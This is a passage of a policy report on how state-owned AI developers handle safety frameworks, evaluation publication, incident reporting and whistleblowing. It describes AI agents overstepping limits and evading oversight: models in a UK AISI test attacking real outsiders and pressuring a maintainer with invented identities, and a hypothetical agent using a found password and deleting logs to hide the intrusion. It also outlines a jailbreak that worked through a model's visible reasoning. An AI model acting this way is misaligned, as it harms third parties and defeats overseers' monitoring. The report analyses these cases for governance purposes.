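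| Level | Deployment: what the safeguards must withstand | Security: what the protection must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures for catastrophic risks | No new measures; the model may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | A determined user trying to get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by a malicious person or group, which should be highly unlikely to succeed |
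| 3 | Sophisticated attempts at misuse | Concerted attempts at theft with support from state programmes |
| 4 | Concerted attempts at misuse with support from state programmes | Concerted attempts at theft with support from state programmes |

If G42 cannot reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict the model's release. If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause work on making the model more capable. Several private developers have no such rule for pausing development.

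The top two security levels are hard to tell apart. G42 describes level 4 as "maximum safeguards", but both levels must resist state-backed theft. More importantly, the levels cover governments only as outside attackers. They do not cover a government asking for a model, or for a version without safeguards, through the company's own chairman, which in G42's case is at least as likely as theft.

### Who enforces it

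G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee the framework and announced four members, all of whom worked at the company: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI. The members report serious breaches to G42's executive leadership committee. That committee approves changes to the framework, so executives who might want to release a model also decide whether to change a rule that blocks its release.

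G42 promised annual outside reviews and annual transparency reports. It has kept at least part of the second promise by publishing its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in October 2025, eight months after the framework. The company planned to update the report every year.

The report describes a larger bureaucracy than the framework did. The board has become a committee that also handles sensitive uses of AI, and a separate review committee can recommend changes to projects or, in extreme cases, halt them. An executive council sits above both, takes its authority from G42's chief executive and reports to the company's board. In October 2025 the council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not done much yet. The company also reported that 92% of full-time staff had completed basic AI training and that an outside firm ran its anonymous hotline.

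G42 described outside audits as a future plan, writing that it "will conduct annual external governance audits". It may have commissioned one since. But in the framework, G42 promises only a review of whether the document is adequate, which an auditor could complete without examining any models, and does not commit to publishing the findings.

The report contains no results from tests for biological or cyber capabilities. Its case study on "independent AI evaluation" describes two public leaderboards that G42 and its health company M42 developed, one for medical models and one for Arabic text. The leaderboards are useful and other people can run them, but they are not independent tests of dangerous capabilities, because G42 designed them and they measure qualities such as helpfulness and clinical safety.

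Descriptions of what the framework covers are also slightly inconsistent. According to the transparency report, the framework's thresholds include risks from "autonomous decision-making". But the thresholds that METR quotes cover only biology and cyberattacks, and G42 describes autonomy on its website as something it might add. An outside auditor would probably have caught this inconsistency.

### How G42 scores against private developers

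Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and loses marks for wording such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

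| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

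G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none of the twelve frameworks scored well. A company that adopted the best practices from all of them would still score only 51%.

G42 ranks third largely because of its governance score. Without the governance criteria, its average falls to about 20% and it drops to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23% each. Governance is also where a score based on documents is least informative about a company like G42, because the score gives credit for describing a committee and its duties but cannot show whether four employees would stop a launch that Sheikh Tahnoon wanted.

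Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. Private developers also break commitments. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model report, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also had a conflict of interest, which they disclose in a footnote, because they did the study at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They published their reasons for every score so readers can check them, but the two organisations that have examined G42's framework most closely both helped write it.

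The scores are also ageing. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What the other state-owned developers publish

Much less information is public about the remaining developers. The table covers a recent, relatively well-documented model from each. "Unknown" means the answer could be yes or no. "Open" means anyone can download the item.

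| Developer and model | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside tests | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, ALLaM 34B | Unknown | Unknown | A small test through the chat app | Described in outline for earlier versions | Closed; a smaller version is open |
| MBZUAI, K2 Think V2 | Unknown | Unknown; refusal tests for the first K2 Think | A security firm broke the first version's safeguards | Open | Open |
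| TII, Falcon-H1 | None as of Stelling and colleagues' study | Unknown | Unknown | Partly open for earlier models | Open |
| Sber, GigaChat preview | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open |
| China Telecom, TeleChat | Unknown | Unknown | Chinese regulator's content tests | Partly open for an earlier model | Open |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Intern-S1 | Yes, July 2025 | Yes, on models from several developers | Chinese regulator tested an earlier model | Partly open | Open |
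| ETH Zurich and EPFL, Apertus | Unknown | Unknown; published refusal tests | Unknown | Open | Open |

Several developers have published results of refusal tests, which show whether a model turns down harmful requests. Only the Shanghai AI Laboratory has clearly published results of dangerous-capability tests, which matter more for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals.

The Shanghai laboratory's framework, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, is the closest Chinese equivalent of the Seoul model. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory is a research institute as well as a developer, which may explain why it publishes on these subjects when China Telecom does not seem to.

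A test of ALLaM shows how little outsiders can learn about a closed model. In August 2025 the researcher Omer Nacar ran 23 prompts five times each on ALLaM 34B through Humain's chat app, and had three American models grade the 115 answers. The safety answers averaged 4.54 out of 5. That is a reasonable sign that the app refuses crude requests, but 23 prompts, only some of them about safety, cannot show what the underlying model can do.

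An "unknown" is stronger evidence that a developer ran no tests if developers like it usually publish when they do test. Suppose half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities, and 80% of those that test publish something about it. The chance that a developer that publishes nothing ran tests is then only about 17%. If only 20% of those that test publish, perhaps because they have no sceptical investors to reassure or because a ministry prefers silence, the chance rises to about 44%. Silence from Sber about a new flagship model is therefore much weaker evidence of missing tests than silence from OpenAI, which would be alarming.

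Humain and Sber may do safety testing, but the public can't give them credit for tests it has no evidence of. A developer can end this uncertainty by publishing even a two-page summary. TII is in a worse position than the others because it promised a framework and had not delivered one at the time of the study.

### Apertus and public ownership

Apertus is the best evidence that a publicly owned developer can be more open than a private one. The Swiss universities that developed it released the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data along with the weights. They respected website owners' requests to keep AI crawlers away, even for pages collected before the request, and published documentation for the EU's AI Act.

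With access to a model's training data and intermediate versions, the public can make safety checks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not allow. A biologist worried about weapons could search the training data for laboratory protocols on dangerous viruses. If the model seems to contain information it shouldn't, a researcher can check the intermediate versions to find out when that information first appeared.

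ETH Zurich and EPFL are open about how they made Apertus, but this is different from being open about risk. The training data doesn't show what the universities would do if a much more capable successor turned out to be good at cyberattacks. A safety framework would set that out, and it matters more for a fully open model than for a closed one because the universities can't take back weights they have released.

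Public ownership is also unlikely to have caused the openness. The Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit in Seattle, is about as open with its OLMo models, while Humain is state-owned and keeps ALLaM 34B closed. The Swiss universities and the Allen Institute are both research organisations that do not need to sell their models. Apertus was also well behind the frontier when it came out, so the universities gave away few commercial secrets and probably no dangerous ones. A publicly owned model capable enough to worry the intelligence services would be a better test of Swiss openness.

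### The halt on American evaluation reports

Governments, as well as developers, decide what to publish. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISSI, the American testing centre then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber tests. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not confirm the reason for the pause, and its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

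On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause in CAISI's publication of research on frontier AI models. He wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was reportedly one of the officials who had ordered the pause (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

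Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also valued the centre's reports on Chinese models, such as its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, because they help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". His argument was mainly about American competitiveness, and he didn't claim that the public has a right to know how dangerous American models are.

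The halt turned out to be partial. A list of the centre's work on the website of NIST, its parent agency, includes three model assessments published since the order:

- **GLM-5.2**, from Z.ai. The centre dated its assessment 8 July and released it on 17 July.
- **Kimi K3**, from Moonshot. The centre and the UK AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities on 23 July.
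- **GLM-5.3**, from Z.ai, which came out on 14 August.

All three models are Chinese. The centre also still publishes on methods, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The public does not get reports on named American models, which were rare even before June. The best-known examples date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

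The pattern could have innocent explanations. American companies give the centre confidential access under agreements, whereas anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking. The public may also have more need of warnings about open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. But a government that publishes test results for its foreign rivals' models and keeps its own companies' results secret gives the public a misleading picture, even if every report is accurate. A government would have a stronger motive to do this if it owned shares in the companies.

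### What secrecy protects

The argument for secrecy is that a published evaluation can help attackers. A full report may reveal which model is best at breaking into networks, which tricks get past its safeguards, and which steps it cannot complete, so that a skilled attacker knows to do those by hand.

When MBZUAI and G42 released the first version of K2 Think in September 2025, it showed users its reasoning in detail. The security company Adversa AI reported within hours that it had used this reasoning to get around the model's safeguards. Each refusal revealed part of the rule behind it, so the testers could adjust their next attempt. Official reports that explained exactly why a model refused would carry a similar risk.

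The Kimi K3 report is a good case for judging how much harm publication does. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

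For open-weight models, publishing the main test results seems clearly to do more good than harm. A criminal could learn from them that Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and will cooperate. But a capable criminal would soon have found this out anyway, because anyone could already try the model and Moonshot planned to release the weights four days later. A hospital's security manager is less likely to run such tests, and gains more from reading that a free model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network.

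Whether to publish test results is harder to decide for closed models. The centre tests American ones with some safeguards switched off, so its results describe abilities that ordinary users can't easily reach, and criminals can't reproduce the tests. An attacker is therefore less likely to know the information already, but would also find it harder to use unless someone stole the model or found a way round the safeguards. A report that gave only a score probably wouldn't do real harm, but one that described a way round the safeguards would if it came out before the company had fixed the problem.

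But secrecy also prevents outside checking. CAISI's published 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 described the benchmarks, set-up and statistics, so other researchers could look for mistakes. According to NIST's summary, GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. Nobody outside government can check and correct such findings in a secret report. Secrecy also weakens rules like G42's shortcut, which depends on good evaluations of other companies' models. And if officials hide a bad result, outsiders can't tell whether they did so for security reasons or to protect a company their government owns.

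### Ways to publish part of an evaluation

A government can publish a summary and withhold the details, as the Kimi K3 report does for American models. It says the most cyber-capable ones averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, but doesn't give each model's result. This shows readers roughly how dangerous the best models are while giving attackers little they can use. However, customers and courts can't tell from an average which company has a problem, and that is often what they need to know about a state-owned developer.

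Publication can also wait until the problem is fixed. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days before they disclose a flaw. In a related case, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). As of Stelling and colleagues' study, Z.ai had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so a developer's conduct can be better than its published documents suggest. A delay needs a fixed end date, though, because a ministry that sets its own deadline can keep extending it.

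Another option is to let a few outsiders with security clearances read everything and report on it in public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of members of Parliament, does this for the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, but the committee must state in each report whether this has happened, and it usually marks the gaps with asterisks, so readers at least know that something is missing. The arrangement's weak point is timing. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the report did not come out until July 2020, after he had won an election.

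The independence of cleared reviewers depends on who grants their clearances. In the United States the executive branch does, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have generally refused to review the merits of a denial. According to Budd's letter, the June order also lets the NSA's director decide when developers and researchers may see the assessments. In Abu Dhabi or Riyadh the developer's owner could choose the reviewers and withdraw their access after an unwelcome report. Foreign experts would be harder to intimidate, but no government is likely to show them its most sensitive results.

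A public register of tested models is the least demanding option for a state-owned developer and may be the most useful. A testing body could list every model it has tested, with the date, the areas covered and a short outcome such as "below threshold", "above threshold" or "withheld". Publishing this would not help anyone attack a network. It would stop officials from quietly dropping an embarrassing evaluation, because journalists and customers would ask why the state-owned developer's result was withheld. The register would have to include the government's own models from the day testing starts, since officials who can decide later what to list will be tempted to leave out bad results.

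## Incident reporting when developer and authority belong to the same state

Testing can miss problems, so regulators also want to know when a model has done something dangerous. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuous sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. When a state-owned developer notifies an authority in its own country, one part of the government is reporting to another.

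### How a report can get stuck

Incident reporting normally has six steps. Someone at the developer detects what the model did, managers decide whether it is a reportable incident, and the developer notifies an authority. Someone then investigates, the authority warns others who may face the same problem, and the public eventually gets an account. A government that is both owner and authority can block any of these steps, some much more easily than others.

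An owner can weaken detection without hiding anything, by not paying for people and software to search the records of what its models do. Even a developer that searches can miss incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August staff found a fourth case, dating from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

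METR planned to investigate these incidents for eight weeks, and Anthropic had agreed to let its employees share confidential information. Preparation for the review uncovered an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. A state-owned developer that never expects an outside review has less reason to check its own search for missed incidents.

A shared owner can probably stop a report most easily while the developer is still deciding whether to file it. Legal reporting deadlines usually start when the developer learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred, so a chairman who asks for more analysis can postpone the deadline without breaking it. If managers decide that the event was too minor to report, nobody outside the company will know that they made a decision.

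Notification can become a formality. If a minister sits on the developer's board, they may hear about an incident before the regulator, and a phone call may replace the written report that would have started an investigation. The owner may also run any investigation itself, as China's railway ministry at first did after a 2011 high-speed rail crash. Officials can then classify the findings, which keeps them from other developers as well as the public.

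### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Can the public request the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Yes, but the Commission has broad grounds to refuse |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | No |
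| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently not |
| China's incident reporting measures | 1 to 4 hours | Depends on who runs the network | Very unlikely |

The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reports without undue delay, and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

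California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly. A "critical safety incident" usually means that someone has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophe has begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is nearly the same, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

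China's measures, in force since 1 November 2025, have the shortest deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote them for network incidents in general, not for AI. Operators of critical infrastructure, which probably include China Telecom, must tell their sector's regulator and the police within an hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. A central ministry, or a body directly under one, has two hours to tell the ministry's own cybersecurity office. That office is required to pass on only the more serious cases, so if a ministry trained a model, a moderate incident would have to be reported only within the ministry.

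The measures also set damage thresholds for reporting, such as direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or a leak of at least a million people's personal data. A model that deceived its supervisors but caused no damage would probably fall below every threshold.

Under the European or American rules, a state-owned developer can report an incident to a foreign authority that its owner does not control. If Humain reported an incident to the EU's AI Office, the Saudi government could not order officials there to disregard it. The same is true to a lesser extent inside the United States, where a company owned by the federal government would report to state officials in California and New York. A Chinese state company, by contrast, reports only to other parts of the Chinese state.

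The public sees very little information about incidents in any of these places. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and New York's law seems to do the same. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits names. In Europe, anyone can ask the Commission for a document, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, an investigation or public security. China's rules on open government information exclude state secrets and anything officials think could threaten social stability.

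The usual argument for confidentiality is that companies report more candidly when journalists and competitors won't read the report. But a state-owned developer that reports confidentially to an authority in its own country may be informing only its owner. The same could happen with the confidential sharing allowed under the Seoul commitments.

### American guidance on AI control incidents

The United States has no federal duty to report AI incidents. A broader rule for critical infrastructure would require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form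 While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

In October 2026 the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published voluntary guidance that fits AI much better. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt or the agent is still in training. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

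These definitions would catch many events that California's law would not. They exclude cases where an attacker manipulated the agent, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent's resulting actions as instructed. This exclusion makes sense for research on misbehaving models, but an embarrassed developer can use it as an obvious excuse by saying that someone hacked the agent.

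The guidance recommends ten practices, from preparation to reporting, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These are separate audiences for a private company, but a national laboratory is already part of the government, so only the affected parties and the public would add an outside check. The guidance also recommends channels for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. Both would help a state-owned developer more than another notice to a ministry would.

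Responsibilities in an incident are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent on 2 November, after the May workshop on managing AI incidents, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### When a British government body had an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models but does not develop them. In July 2026, a model that AISI was running attacked people outside the government.

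AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

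The agents' behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Over the following days they reviewed the other runs, told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other people affected. AISI did not say in this account when it told ministers, Anthropic or OpenAI. It went public on 4 August, a week after detection. The same day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would conduct its own investigation.

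On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its tests. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the situation in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model had gone beyond the exercise.

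This is a good record for a state body. AISI published within a week, sooner than California's 15-day deadline, although no British law required it to publish. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, that it had not monitored the runs as they happened, and that some of the task instructions were wrong. The models had been acting against real targets for about three days before anyone at AISI noticed.

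AISI would have found it hard to stay silent, though. The malicious code was on a public website, and at least one maintainer had already challenged it. The models also belonged to two American companies, so the story was as much about Anthropic as about the British government, and finding dangerous behaviour is AISI's job. A ministry whose own flagship model attacked someone would have more to lose by disclosing the attack, and if the attack stayed inside its own network, no maintainer could contradict the ministry.

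Independent checking was also incomplete. In August AISI said it intended METR to carry out a third-party review and was still working out the scope. The October analyses came from AISI, the tester, and Anthropic, the developer. Both had an interest in the result, but their interests differed because a fault in the test would reflect badly on AISI and a fault in the model would reflect badly on Anthropic. If one government had owned both, either fault would have reflected badly on that government.

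California's law would probably not have required a report of the incident, because nobody died or was injured and Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not its own developer. The Record noted that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. One reasonable answer would be to require developers and testers to report serious attacks on outsiders, even failed ones.

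### One invented incident under each set of rules

A hypothetical company is wholly owned by its home government and is training a model large enough to fall under all of these rules. During a coding exercise, an agent running the unfinished model finds an administrator's password in a shared file. It uses the password to log in to a supplier's storage system, copies some files, and deletes the log entries that recorded the login. An engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $200,000.

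In Europe, this is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that had signed the code would have five days to report it. The code covers risks during a model's development as well as after release. But the company could argue that the breach was not serious, or that its duties have not started because it hasn't yet put the model on the European market.

In California and New York, whether the incident must be reported depends on the deleted log entries. No report would be due if the model had merely used a password, but by deleting the entries it arguably deceived its developer to avoid monitoring. The company would still have to conclude that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a judgement that a nervous board could easily get wrong.

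The loss is well below the 5 million yuan threshold in China's measures, so the company would probably have no duty to report the incident. Under the American guidance, the incident is a clear example of a control incident, but the company can decide whether to tell anyone.

The table assumes that the company interprets each rule honestly, treats the deletion as deception and resolves the incident within a month. Days are counted from when the engineer notices the incident.

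| Rules | Who knows after one day | Who knows after fifteen days | Who knows after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company and probably its owner | Also the AI Office and perhaps a national regulator | The same people, who now have a final report |
| California SB 53 | The company and probably its owner | Also the state's emergency office | Perhaps the governor and legislators; the public sees an anonymous total |
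| New York RAISE Act | The company and probably its owner | Also the Department of Financial Services | Perhaps other state officials; the public sees at most an anonymous summary |
| China's measures | The company and probably its owner | Nobody else by law | Nobody else by law |
| American voluntary guidance | The company and probably its owner | Anyone the company chooses to tell | Anyone the company chooses to tell |

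In every case the government learns of the incident first as the company's owner and only later, if at all, as its regulator. No official source would tell the public the company's name under any of these rules. The supplier might notice the intrusion in its own records and complain, and that risk may be the company's best reason to report honestly. If the agent had broken into another part of the same company, no outsider would have had records to check. If a company read every reporting trigger narrowly, the results in the other four rows could be the same as in China's.

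### What states owe each other after Chernobyl

Before 1986, no general treaty required a government to tell its neighbours about a nuclear accident. Early on 26 April that year, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government had built the plant, and it both owned and regulated it. At first it did not tell its public or other countries about the explosion. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet government about it, and Soviet television broadcast a short statement that evening.

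Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force in October 1986. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The state reporting the accident must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any countries that may be affected what happened, when and exactly where. It must then provide further information, such as the likely cause and the weather conditions that will affect where the material spreads.

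The duty to report falls on the state whether the facility belongs to the government or to a private company under its jurisdiction. The convention also covers military reactors, but not accidents with nuclear weapons. States can report those voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

The convention covers only accidents with effects abroad, so a near-disaster contained inside one plant does not trigger it. It also lets the state that had the accident decide whether it applies, with no inspectors to check and no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106, but no country admitted to being the source. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded in 2019 that the cloud had most likely come from a nuclear reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals, where the state company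 Rosatom runs the Mayak complex. Rosatom denied that Mayak was responsible.

Foreign instruments detected the 1986 Chernobyl release before the Soviet government reported it. The biggest difficulty for a similar reporting system for AI is that other countries may be unable to detect an unreported incident. A model that has learned to deceive its testers in a Riyadh or Shanghai data centre leaves no trace abroad. A model that attacks a foreign company does leave records on the victim's computers, but tracing it to its developer may be much harder than tracing a radioactive cloud to its source.

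A narrow duty could still work. Governments might agree to warn each other when an AI agent run by a developer in their country has attacked systems in another country without instructions, or has copied its own parameters to computers abroad. The victims might find out anyway, so a government would reveal few secrets by warning them, and early warning would help them repair the damage. AISI did something similar without a treaty when it told GitHub, an American company, what its test had done.

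A broad reporting duty that included near-misses would be more useful for safety but much harder for governments to agree on. A report that a state laboratory's model had escaped its controls would also reveal roughly how capable the model was. Governments that see AI as a military advantage are unlikely to share that information with rivals, and a government that did share it might worry that its rivals were not doing the same.

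International health law partly addresses the problem of governments that do not report incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a potential international emergency. The organisation can also consider reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. An AI oversight body with this power could act on a complaint from a hacked company without waiting for the developer's government to report the incident.

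No such body exists for AI. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI, the network met in Seoul in 2026 to work on good testing practice. The network might be a place to agree on definitions, but its members are government testers, and an institute can hardly report its own government's developer to foreign colleagues if ministers forbid it.

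### Staff who report problems

If an owner blocks a report, an employee may be the only person who can get the information out. California's SB 53 protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law is of little use to engineers in places such as Abu Dhabi or Moscow.

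The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers in both the public and private sectors, and the AI Office has a secure channel for tips. An engineer at a state-owned company with a European office could use this channel. However, the directive does not override national rules on classified information, and each country can decide how to treat national security.

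Secrecy laws weaken whistleblower protection because they can make the report itself a crime. Britain's main whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure that breaks another law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for civil servants to disclose certain damaging information about defence or intelligence, and it allows no public interest defence. A civil servant who leaks a test result from a classified project risks prison, while an employee of a private developer who leaks the same result usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit.

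A revision of China's secrecy law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Staff at public institutions can get into trouble for sharing information even when it is not formally secret. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor at a public hospital, for warning colleagues in a private chat about what turned out to be Covid-19. After Li died of the disease and the public protested, a central government inquiry told the police to withdraw the reprimand.

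The usual compromise is to let people with secret information take it to a cleared official outside their chain of command. American intelligence staff, for example, can complain to an inspector general, who can pass urgent matters to Congress through the director of national intelligence. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director, after consulting the Justice Department, did not forward it by the seven-day legal deadline. Congress received it in late September, and only because the inspector general had told the intelligence committees that it existed.

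## What foreign governments, suppliers and customers can require

Foreigners who control something a state-owned AI developer needs can set conditions without the owner's permission. The government that owns the developer can overrule its own testers, classify an incident report or ignore a whistleblower's complaint, but it can't force an American company to sell it chips or Europeans to buy its model. How much the conditions achieve depends on what they require and whether anyone checks that the developer meets them.

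### Conditions on chip sales to the Gulf

Nvidia needs a US export licence to sell advanced chips to Humain in Saudi Arabia or G42 in the UAE. On 19 November 2025 the US government allowed each company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance.

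This is enough computing power to train a frontier model. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, 35,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, in about 33 days. The approval was therefore a good opportunity to ask for safety tests as well.

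The Commerce Department probably did not ask for them, though it is hard to be sure because its requirements do not appear to be public. In January, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publicising the requirements. In export control, "security" usually means keeping technology away from thieves, smugglers and hostile governments. The best public guide to the requirements is a licensing programme for foreign data centres that the same bureau created in October 2024. Applicants have to describe their physical and network security and their customers, allow US officials to inspect the site and report regularly on their chips. They do not have to find out whether their own models could help someone make a biological weapon.

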